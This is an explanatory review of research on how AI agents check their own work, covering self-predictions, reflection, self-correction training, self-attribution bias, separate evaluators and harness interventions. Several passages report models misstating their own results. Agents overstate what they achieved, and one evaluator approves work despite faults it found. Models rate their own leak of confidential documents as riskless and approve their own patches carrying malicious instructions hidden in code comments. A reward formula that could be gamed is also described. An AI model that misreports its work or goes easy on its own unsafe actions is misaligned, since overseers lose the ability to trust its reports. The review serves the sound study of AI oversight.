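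For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that didn't, so it seems to have reduced GPT's general optimism without helping it tell the two apart. When most attempts fail, subtracting a constant from every estimate would also bring the average closer to the truth. Kaddour and colleagues instead applied a standard statistical correction to the ordinary reviews, which cut GPT's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

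Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A useful review should produce this pattern, but with so few tasks it could still be chance (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per review against $0.23.

Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave higher estimates to its own patches than to Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, and both were overconfident about each other's work as well as their own.

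### Why a later review can still be better

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks, such as washing the agent's face and then eating some bread. The agent received a first-person image of the room and a text description of its own state and the objects in view. In about half of the runs, the simulation disrupted the work, for example by making the agent drop something or stopping it before it reached its destination.

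Before starting a task, the agent forecast which requirements it would meet, and afterwards it reported which ones it had met. Each time, it also gave the probability that its list was exactly right. For all eight models, the report was more accurate than the forecast, but the models still tended to overstate what they had achieved.

Separating accuracy and calibration from discrimination, the ranking ability that AUROC measures, makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

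In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts ten tasks and completes four. Beforehand, it predicts success on all ten, with 90% confidence for the four it will complete and 80% for the other six. Its accuracy is only 40% and its confidence is far too high, but its discrimination is perfect because it is more confident in every correct prediction than in any wrong one. Afterwards, it judges eight of the ten outcomes correctly, with 90% confidence in every judgement. Its accuracy has doubled and its calibration is much better, but its confidence no longer helps identify the two mistakes.

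The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found that a model's calibration can improve while its ranking gets worse. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, calibration error fell between forecast and review for all eight models. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose for five but fell for three, including GPT-6 Luna, which went from 0.87 to 0.81. In the coding study, the gap between predicted and actual success narrowed after the work for Gemini and Claude, though their ranking got slightly worse.

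The AUROC figures also measure different things. A coding agent estimated whether the patch worked, so its AUROC reflects how well it told successes from failures. A household agent estimated whether its own report was right, so correctly reporting a failure with high confidence improved its score.

The evidence available to the agents probably matters too. A household agent can check whether the bread is still on the floor, and the text lists its hunger level. It could not know before starting what the simulation would disrupt. The coding reviewers, by contrast, had to predict the program's behaviour from reading a patch, without running it.

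#### Errors at the level of single steps

The household agents were less reliable when they judged single actions. After each action, they reported whether it had made progress, changed nothing or caused a setback. They recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks.

In one run, the simulation made an agent drop its bread. The agent concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although its hunger level hadn't changed and the bread was in view. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. When the simulation then made it drop the mop, the model reported no change with 99% confidence.

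A mistake about one step also affected the agent's forecast for the whole task. When an agent falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of final completion rose by an average of 30.6 points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3. Estimates of progress so far also got worse late in the run, when they were 10.6 to 22.0 points too high. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent then has to track both unfinished requirements and finished ones, some of which may no longer be met.

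Confidence in the step reports was more informative for some models than for others. When reports were compared only within the same run, which removes differences between easy and hard tasks, the AUROC was 0.82 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.50, or chance level, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yang and colleagues reduced every model's overconfidence by rescaling its probabilities to fit results from other tasks. A harness could use Terra's rescaled probabilities to decide which steps to check again, but using Gemini's would be no better than picking steps at random.

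### Reflection as a routine

Asking for a probability at least commits the model to an answer. A cheaper and looser approach is to tell the agent to reflect every few steps and hope that it corrects itself. In a pilot study from May 2026, Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, tried this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two open models from 2024. (This is Fan Huang, not Jie Huang, the first author of the 2023 paper.)

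Each model worked through 60 problems, ten from each of six areas, including olympiad maths, household planning and software repair. After every three steps, the model had to go through a checklist covering its current state, consistency, assumptions, direction and next step. It wrote the checklist in the same stream of text as the work, which can make a checker more lenient.

Huang examined 100 of Qwen's reflections and classed 90 as boilerplate. In a typical one, Qwen wrote that it had found no contradictions or unsupported assumptions, that the work was on track and that it would continue. Only 8 identified a real problem or led to a change. Olympiad maths had the highest share of reflections with some substance, at 5 of 20. All the reflections on household planning and financial questions were boilerplate.

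Reflection changed the answer in 1 of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's. With so few runs, Qwen's true rate of changed answers could be as high as 8.9%, but that would still be low for models that got most of the harder problems wrong. The checklist also caused problems for Llama, which got stuck repeating text in 23% of its runs and hit the length limit before finishing in a quarter of them.

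Llama's count of zero is weaker evidence than Qwen's count of one, because 85% of Llama's runs contained no proper reflection. Llama mostly ignored the format and wrote its own short checklists. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so the pilot can't show how a newer model would use the same checklist. In a larger experiment with the same two models, Huang tested 24 methods for having a model verify answers, some of which used tools or a second model. The methods accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong answers.

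#### Forcing a diagnosis

If free-form reflection turns into boilerplate, making the model name a specific error might help. Zhou tried this in April 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA. After a failed attempt, the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for avoiding it. The types included looking in the wrong passage, inventing a fact and giving the right answer in the wrong format. The software blocked any token that would have broken the required structure, so every diagnosis was well formed.

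The evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer, so the model had to explain its failures but not notice them. This mainly tested whether it could locate its errors, and the model did badly. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, it blamed the format of the answer. In 58 cases, it then repeated the same formatting error on every remaining attempt.

Accuracy was 38% with the forced structure and 50% with free-form reflection. With the structure, the model missed 23 questions that it answered correctly with free-form reflection, and correctly answered 11 that it otherwise missed. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). Zhou thinks the format used up capacity that the small model needed for reasoning. The scoring required a strict match with the reference, so it may also have rejected some answers over trivial differences in wording, in which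 case some of the formatting diagnoses were right. A valid structure ensures that the harness can read the diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

#### Whole plans and single steps

The results for plans are more encouraging. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six open models (three sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5) review and rewrite their own plans. The models either planned a whole task before acting or saw a run in progress and chose only the next step. Some review prompts listed six error types to look for, such as breaking a constraint or misusing a tool, and others contained a general request for criticism.

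| Who reviewed, and how | Change for whole plans | Change for single next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with error list | +12.7 to +29.3 points | −16.7 to 0 |
| Same model, general request | −4.7 to +6.7 | −11.3 to +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with error list | +25.3 to +38.0 | +0.7 to +9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general request | +3.3 to +26.7 | 0 to +8.0 |

With the error list, every model improved its own whole plans, and InternVL3.5-241B rose from 22.0% to 51.3% correct. The same kind of review made the next step worse for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. InternVL3.5-30B dropped the most, from 60.0% to 43.3%.

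Sun and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, since a single next step often needs little further thought. The starting scores probably also contribute. Before the review, between 9% and 31% of the whole plans were correct, compared with 60% to 79% of the next steps. A review that fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones would raise accuracy by 5.6 points if 22% were right at the start, but lower it by 5.8 points if 79% were. A model can therefore look good at self-review on hard problems and bad at it on easy ones, even if its judgement is equally good on both.

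When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the reviews, the six models still did the rewriting but now gained on nearly every comparison. They could act on good criticism, so much of the problem was that they didn't produce it themselves. Claude may also have included parts of the solution in its comments, in which case the six models needed less skill at fixing errors than these gains suggest.

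### What training changes

These reviews all relied on prompts, but developers can also train a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed why the obvious method, training the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, works poorly.

Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 52.6% of the maths problems in the MATH set correctly on its first attempt, but only 41.4% on its second. The second attempt corrected 4.6% of all answers and made 15.8% wrong that had been right. Between attempts, the model was told that its solution might contain an error, which may have encouraged needless changes.

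Training on the model's own successful corrections made the drop between attempts slightly larger. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers produced a gain of 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second. The researchers then added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. With these examples added, the model trained on pairs scored 55.0% on both attempts, and none of its answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

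Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons why training a model to correct itself can fail. The trained model makes different mistakes from those in its training examples, so the corrections it learned don't carry over well. It can also score well in training by giving its best answer first and barely editing it, without learning to correct mistakes.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts by rewarding good results. The first stage rewards correct second answers and penalises first answers that move away from the original model's, so that the improvement doesn't all go into the first attempt. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. The method needs an answer key only during training, to calculate the rewards.

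After this training, the second attempt was 4.4 points better than the first, instead of 11.2 points worse. Most of the improvement came from the model learning to leave right answers alone. The share of answers that went from right to wrong on the second attempt fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to about 5.8%.

In *ReflexiCoder* (March 2026), Jiang, Shen and colleagues applied a similar idea to programming. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason, write a program, reflect on possible bugs and then write a revised program, all in one response. During training, the harness ran every version of the program against tests, but the finished model revises its program without test results.

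In simplified form, a response with *n* reflections earns

reward = 1 + *P*(*n*) × (0.5 × *T* + *E*)

if it follows the required format, and nothing if it doesn't. *P*(*n*) is a penalty factor that stays at 1 for up to five reflections and then shrinks. *T* rewards a final program that passes all the tests, with additions for each revision that improves the program and deductions for each one that makes it worse. *E* rewards efficiency. It is 1/*n* if the final program is good enough, plus the improvement from first to last version divided by roughly the number of extra reflections, or by 1 if there are none.

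A program that is good after one reflection therefore earns an efficiency score of at least 1, while the first part of that score falls to a half after two reflections. As written, the formula also creates an awkward incentive, because a first draft that fails every test and is then repaired earns nearly a full point more for efficiency than one that was right from the start.

The trained model is much better at programming, but little of the gain comes from reflecting while it works:

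| Test set | Qwen3-8B | Trained, reflection off | Trained, reflection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

Switching reflection on raised the model's scores by between 0.2 and 1.9 points. On HumanEval, it solved two more of the 164 problems. Practising corrections during training seems to have taught the model to write better code on its first attempt, since it scored an average of 5.2 points higher on three harder test sets than a version trained only on whether its program passed. It also used fewer tokens with reflection on than off, because it reasoned more briefly before its first answer.

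The comparison doesn't show how often the model repairs its own drafts, because the scores with reflection off come from separate runs, not from the first drafts of the runs with reflection on. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model learned to exploit the awkward incentive. Jiang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Python problems that fit in a single file, and they note that it doesn't cover large codebases or long-running work, where agents most need to catch an early mistake.

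With reflection enabled, the model reflected exactly once on each of the 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. It did so whether or not its first program was correct, so a harness cannot use the decision to reflect to identify wrong programs.

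## Who does the checking and what evidence they have

In most of the reviews described so far, a model checked its own work, often without new evidence. A harness can change the evaluator, the evidence it receives, or both. The table applies four common arrangements to the airline comparison.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator has to go on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | The request, the airlines' pages, its own notes and its reasons for them | It goes easy on its own work |
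| Same model, fresh conversation | Whatever the harness passes on, such as the request and the finished comparison | It can't check the work against anything the harness left out |
| Separate evaluator model | The same material, read by a model with different weaknesses | It may be too weak or too lenient to help |
| Program or live environment | Delta's page, fetched again | It covers only what someone thought to check |

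Harnesses often combine these. For example, a separate evaluator can operate a live product, or a model in a fresh conversation can query a database.

### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

The easiest way to get a review is to ask the agent a follow-up question, such as "Is this correct?" Everything needed for the review is already in the model's context window, and the harness can save money by reusing text the model has already processed.

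In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on where the work appears in a conversation. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated code patches and computer actions under three conditions. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the second, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same response. Models often gave the same work a better rating when it appeared as their own, which the researchers call self-attribution bias.

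In one experiment, a model rated patches for real software problems, and test suites established which patches worked. AUROC, the probability that a working patch is rated above a broken one, was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response. Ranking got worse because the bias raised the scores of broken patches more than those of working ones.

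These figures come from tests with only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.99 is unusually high. The coding reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also judged patches separately from the run that produced them, but their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Their tasks were probably much harder to judge. Using a fresh conversation removes one source of error, but the evaluator still has to be able to tell good work from bad.

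The bias also affected judgements about safety. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that implemented malicious instructions hidden in the code's comments. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

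#### Why a label makes little difference

Khullar and colleagues also left insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the stated author. Each evaluator's average rating typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the evaluator, another model or nobody as the author. Putting another model's patch in the evaluator's previous turn often had little effect either. The bias was strongest when the evaluator had written the work and the conversation presented it as the evaluator's own.

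The researchers think the model somehow recognises its own work, and that having produced it commits the model to it. Labelling a patch as the model's own doesn't recreate that situation, because the patch is still presented as something a user wants reviewed. The researchers have not established what happens inside the model.

Authorship labels can matter in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested how seven models responded to arguments against their answers. When the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average. The label made an argument more persuasive, which is different from making a model lenient towards a patch. A developer who wants a neutral review may as well leave authorship out of the prompt.

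#### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test an evaluator on saved examples, usually written by other models or people. When Khullar and colleagues did this for code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches placed in the evaluator's own turn. But AUROC would fall to around 0.9 once the agent started reviewing its own patches, and a pass mark chosen during testing would let through more broken patches than expected. From the test result alone, a developer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation. The problem only shows up when the evaluator is tested on work it has just produced.

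The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This suggests that haste isn't the cause. The extra reasoning starts from the same conversation, so the model can presumably use it to defend the work as easily as to question it. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, possibly because the added text made the situation less like the one in which the model wrote the work.

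Self-attribution bias, which changes the rating of a single text depending on where it appears, differs from a model's preference for its own style. Other researchers have found that models choose their own writing over someone else's, partly because they favor familiar wording. That preference shows up when a model compares two texts, and it may be justified if the model's own text is better. A fresh conversation should reduce self-attribution bias, but it won't stop a model from favoring its own style.

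The bias was weaker and less consistent on question-answering tasks. The experiments were also simple and used short exchanges rather than long agent runs, so it's unclear how strong the bias would be after hundreds of steps.

#### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at whether models correct a mistake without being asked to. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and let the model continue. The measure was

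blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the mistake is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length. These models could often correct the mistake when it was in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

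Part of the gap may arise because the model's turn looks finished after "the answer is 3", so it can stop writing, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this difference to ordinary training sets having almost no examples of writers correcting their own mistakes.

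The 64.5% comes from planted mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how many real ones a fresh look would catch. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors were moved into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A harness can easily make this change, but most real errors will probably remain.

### What to carry into a fresh conversation

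A fresh conversation also removes information that the evaluator may need. Farrag (2026) measured this loss in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*. The title refers to a method from Google in which one agent, the elephant, develops a software design with a person over a long conversation, and another, the goldfish, reviews the design without having seen that conversation.

Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and had Claude Opus review them. Each reviewer worked in a new session, but some also received the conversation that led to the design.

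| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing from the design | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The design contradicts what the developer agreed | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document contains an error that any reader could spot | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one conversation, the developer wanted pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design set the limit at five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the design cannot know that this is wrong. The 0.2% is low because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reader could detect without the conversation. Farrag did not filter the defects in the first row this way, so that row is more informative.

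Starting a new session and deciding what the reviewer may read are therefore separate choices. A fresh evaluator that sees only the finished airline comparison could approve a table of business-class rules when the user had asked about economy fares. As with relevance checks, it needs the request and the constraints but not the agent's justification. It also needs the source pages to catch factual errors. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might replace the full conversation and give the reviewer less to read, but the experiment didn't test this.

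The last row is compatible with self-attribution bias. The reviewer whose prompt presented the conversation as its own found visible errors almost as often as one without the conversation, but it had not actually written the design. The test therefore resembles those on fixed examples, in which the bias tends to disappear.

The same problem affects the most direct comparison of fresh and same-session reviews. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Scores combined the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review with the full session history scored 27.1%, and a second review with that history scored 21.7%. The fresh session did clearly better than the second review, but its lead over the single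 review could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26).

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat both. Song later re-examined the records and excluded one run, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Nobody could confirm that the model had produced those findings.

The experiment may also have missed self-attribution bias. Song added the errors after the model had produced the work, so they weren't the model's own. Each review ran as a separate process, so the "same-session" reviewer presumably received the history as pasted text. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a fresh session helps an agent review its own mistakes.

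### A different model as evaluator

A fresh conversation doesn't change what the model knows, so if the agent made an error because it misunderstands a kind of problem, a second copy may misunderstand it too. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a pilot in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad maths problems once each. Three different reviewers then checked the same solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini could revise it once.

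| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The self-reviewer found the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. Only 41 of its 59 rejections were correct, compared with 27 of 28 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The self-reviewer's mistaken rejections did little harm because Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of the 18 cases. In the other three, Gemini replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

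This is the opposite of leniency, so self-review can fail even when the evaluator judges its own work harshly. The reviewer in this experiment received the problem and solution as material to judge, rather than continuing the conversation that produced the solution. That may have removed the leniency without making the model better at recognising a correct proof or calculation.

Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0005, compared with *p* = 0.146 for self-review). The difference between the two reviewers' final scores could also be due to chance. The reviewers differed in ability as well as in family, so the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b's unfamiliar perspective helped or it was just better at judging these problems. Tanveer also had to shorten each solution to its last 2,000 characters, so reviewers sometimes judged an answer without seeing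 the early steps.

When Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, was the evaluator, it doubled the number of tokens used without changing any final answers.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Google's released version of the elephant-goldfish method puts a document through five review stages and merges the findings. In Farrag's test, it found 44.9% of the planted defects in an average of about nine minutes, while a single fresh reviewer found 50.4% in under two minutes. All of these reviewers had only the document to work from, so the extra stages added no new evidence.

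### An evaluator that uses the product

Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, published an account in March 2026 of a harness that gives the evaluator much more to work with. The harness builds web applications from prompts of one to four sentences, using three agents:

- A planner expands the prompt into a full product specification. It stays away from technical detail, because a mistake there could carry through the whole build.
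- A generator writes the application. In the first version, it worked on one feature at a time, in blocks called sprints.
- An evaluator opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it like a user. It also tests the program's interfaces and the contents of its database.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. For the sprint on a game's level editor, they settled on 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

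Agreeing on criteria first makes it harder for the evaluator to lower its standards after seeing the work. It also turns a vague question, such as whether the level editor is good, into actions the evaluator can try.

Even so, the evaluator was poor at first. Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, decide they weren't serious and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious places. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would disagree with and rewrote its instructions. Separating the roles did not remove the leniency, but making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

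In the first comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an application whose editors looked reasonable, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, nothing responded to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a game that worked, with some rough physics and a wall too large to jump over. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run.

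When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new test was to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about 4 hours, most of it spent building, and cost $124 in tokens. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as clips that users could not drag along the timeline and a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

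With the newer model, checks became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator could handle reliably alone, but they still helped with parts of the build at the edge of its abilities. A developer who changes models should therefore test whether each check is still worth having.

These are a developer's case studies, not a controlled trial. The game-maker runs differed in planning, scope, budget and design instructions as well as in whether they had an evaluator, and the harness's builder judged the results. The evaluator's logs show that it found real faults, but no one can tell how much of the improvement came from it. The music program doesn't settle this, because the account includes no solo run to compare it with.

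### Showing the reviewer what changed

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, August 2026) is a controlled study that isolates the effect of evidence better. It uses agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The baseline already had a reviewer that compared the screen before and after each action, and the researchers changed how this reviewer received and used the evidence.

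Software first compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered red boxes around the areas that changed and marks where the agent clicked. A model then describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock moving forward a minute. For this step, the model is given the click location but not the intended action, so that the intention doesn't influence the description. The model then receives the intended action and decides whether it succeeded.

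In one task, the agent had to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript. It clicked in the right place, and a thin text cursor appeared. But the ordinary reviewer missed the cursor and reported failure four times in a row, so the agent kept clicking. In another task, the agent entered a course in a timetable and accidentally deleted other entries. The ordinary reviewer looked at the target cell and approved the edit. The new reviewer noticed the missing text elsewhere, so the agent undid the change and tried again.

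The researchers tested four models on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday computer tasks. Success rates rose by 4.28 to 7.38 percentage points, or 5.94 on average. They also report that 12.68% of cases turned from failure to success, 3.27% went the other way and 84.05% failed both times. These shares add up to 100%, but the agents solved about 42% of tasks even with the ordinary reviewer, so the percentages seem to leave out tasks solved both times. If so, the agents gained about 8 in every 100 tasks and lost about 2, which fits the reported average.

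The new reviewer used about 30% more time and tokens per step. But agents finished in 11.5% fewer steps, so a whole task took only about 15% more time and tokens.

Ma and colleagues went through the failed runs of GUI-Owl-32B by hand. With the ordinary reviewer, they blamed 61 of 223 failures on a bad review. In 43 of these, the reviewer missed or misread a change on the screen, and in 18 it saw the change but drew the wrong conclusion. With the new method, these numbers fell to 14 and 13. Better evidence mainly reduced mistakes of perception, and the reviewer could still draw the wrong conclusion from what it saw. In a separate example from the paper, the new reviewer saw that a file's name had become "export.jpg.jpg" but decided that the extra ending didn't matter.

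Adding the red boxes alone barely helped. GUI-Owl-32B solved 37.9% of the tasks with the ordinary reviewer and 38.1% when that reviewer also had the boxes. Having the model describe the changes before judging them raised this to 42.1% without boxes and 44.8% with them. Success fell to 34.3%, below the baseline, when the final judgement relied on the descriptions without screenshots, so a summary of the evidence seems to be a poor replacement for the evidence itself.

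### Reading the state of the machine

Some results never appear on the screen. When an agent types a note, the final screenshot will look the same whether or not the agent saved the note. Sun, Yu and colleagues built an evaluator that can inspect the machine directly after the agent finishes (*VeriCUA*, October 2026).

The checker first explores the device to find out which applications are installed and where they store their data. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and chooses how to test each one, for example by taking a new screenshot, opening a file or querying a database. It can read but not change anything. The harness never accepts the agent's own report that the task is finished without checking it.

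A requirement passes if at least one reading of stored data supports it, and fails only if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise it stays unknown. If an unknown requirement prevents a decision, the evaluator abstains.

In one test, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. An evaluator that saw only the final screenshot approved the run, but VeriCUA counted the files on the device and rejected it.

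On 361 OSWorld tasks, the screenshot evaluator accepted 27.9% of failed runs, and VeriCUA accepted 13.9%. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, the same model as the agent, so the difference wasn't due to a more capable evaluator model. In a similar comparison on Android tasks, switching to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the screenshot evaluator's accuracy only from 78.4% to 79.7%, while VeriCUA scored 90.5% with the weaker model.

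Some of VeriCUA's advantage comes from abstaining on 22% of the OSWorld runs, since the researchers counted every abstention as a rejection. It recognised 71.3% of the successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the screenshot evaluator. When it reached a decision, it was right 88.7% of the time.

On Android, Sun and colleagues also tested the VeriCUA evaluator with access to only the screen. It could decide 45% of cases, compared with 82% when it could also read the machine's stored data. It accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both conditions.

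Checks written as programs can also be unreliable. The researchers also had the model write a checking script for each task without exploring the machine first. On OSWorld, these scripts accepted 25.9% of failed runs, almost as many as the screenshot evaluator. With unfamiliar scientific software, the scripts sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA avoids some of these errors by exploring first, but it used 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per Android run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a script. It is therefore more practical to run VeriCUA once at the end of a task than after every step.

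Even the benchmark's official checkers, whose verdicts were treated as correct in these comparisons, made mistakes. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had marked as failures. According to Sun and colleagues, the official checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. A harness that followed those wrong verdicts would have sent the agent back to redo finished work.

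## What happens after a step is flagged

After an evaluator flags a step, the harness has to select a response. Any response could save a run that was about to fail, but it could also spoil one that was going well, either because the verdict was wrong or because the agent reacts badly to the interruption.

### Ways to respond

| Response | In the airline comparison | How it can damage good work |
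|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the output | The assistant rewrites its finished comparison | It may replace a correct rule with a wrong one |
| Add a warning | The assistant keeps its note about Delta but reads a message that the note may be wrong | It may abandon a correct note or waste steps on it |
| Undo the step and retry | The harness deletes the note, and the assistant reads Delta's page again | The second reading may be worse than the first |
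| Supply a corrected action | A reviewer replaces the search for expiry dates with one for refund rules | The reviewer may not know why the agent chose its action |
| Hand over | The user or a stronger model settles what Delta's rule means | Work stops until someone answers, and a newcomer may miss what the agent has learned |

The harness can undo a step only if it can restore the earlier state. It can delete a note but can't unsend an email, so it has to check irreversible actions before they run. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSentinel, a system that does this for coding agents. A small model reads each proposed action and lets it run, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent until a person supplies missing information or permission.

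Even a mild response to a flagged step can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied runs of Qwen3-14B on the household game ALFWorld at a chosen point. One copy continued as before, while in the other the harness looked at the room again and showed the agent the result. When the agent already had correct information, the extra look turned 2 of 106 tasks from failure to success and 6 from success to failure. When its information was two actions out of date, the extra look turned 17 tasks into successes and 10 into failures. In a separate set of 67 tasks, asking an agent with correct information to rethink its plan lowered its success rate by about 15 points.

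Restarting the whole run is riskier, because a run that would have succeeded loses all its progress. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the chance of success by 7 points on the coding tasks it covers. Restarting only the runs that a judge flags isn't much safer if the judge raises many false alarms. Judges built on GPT-6 models marked a decisive error in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had included as decoys.

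*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the value of a corrected action depended on which action it replaced. GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 handled requests from simulated customers of an online shop. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the harness randomly either ran it directly or sent it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. Luna could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

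Reviews helped GPT-5 nano on average with both look-ups and changes to the shop's records. They clearly helped when it cancelled an order or changed an item, but their effect on payment changes was uncertain. Reviewing Haiku's look-ups made almost no difference overall, although it helped with look-ups of account details.

In a second test, with a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's conversions of dates into timestamps raised its score by 6.9 points. Across all its time and calculation tools, the estimated gain was 1.8 points, and the true gain could have been zero. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of tool calls in the phone test without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some results could be due to chance. They suggest using the results to choose what to test next.

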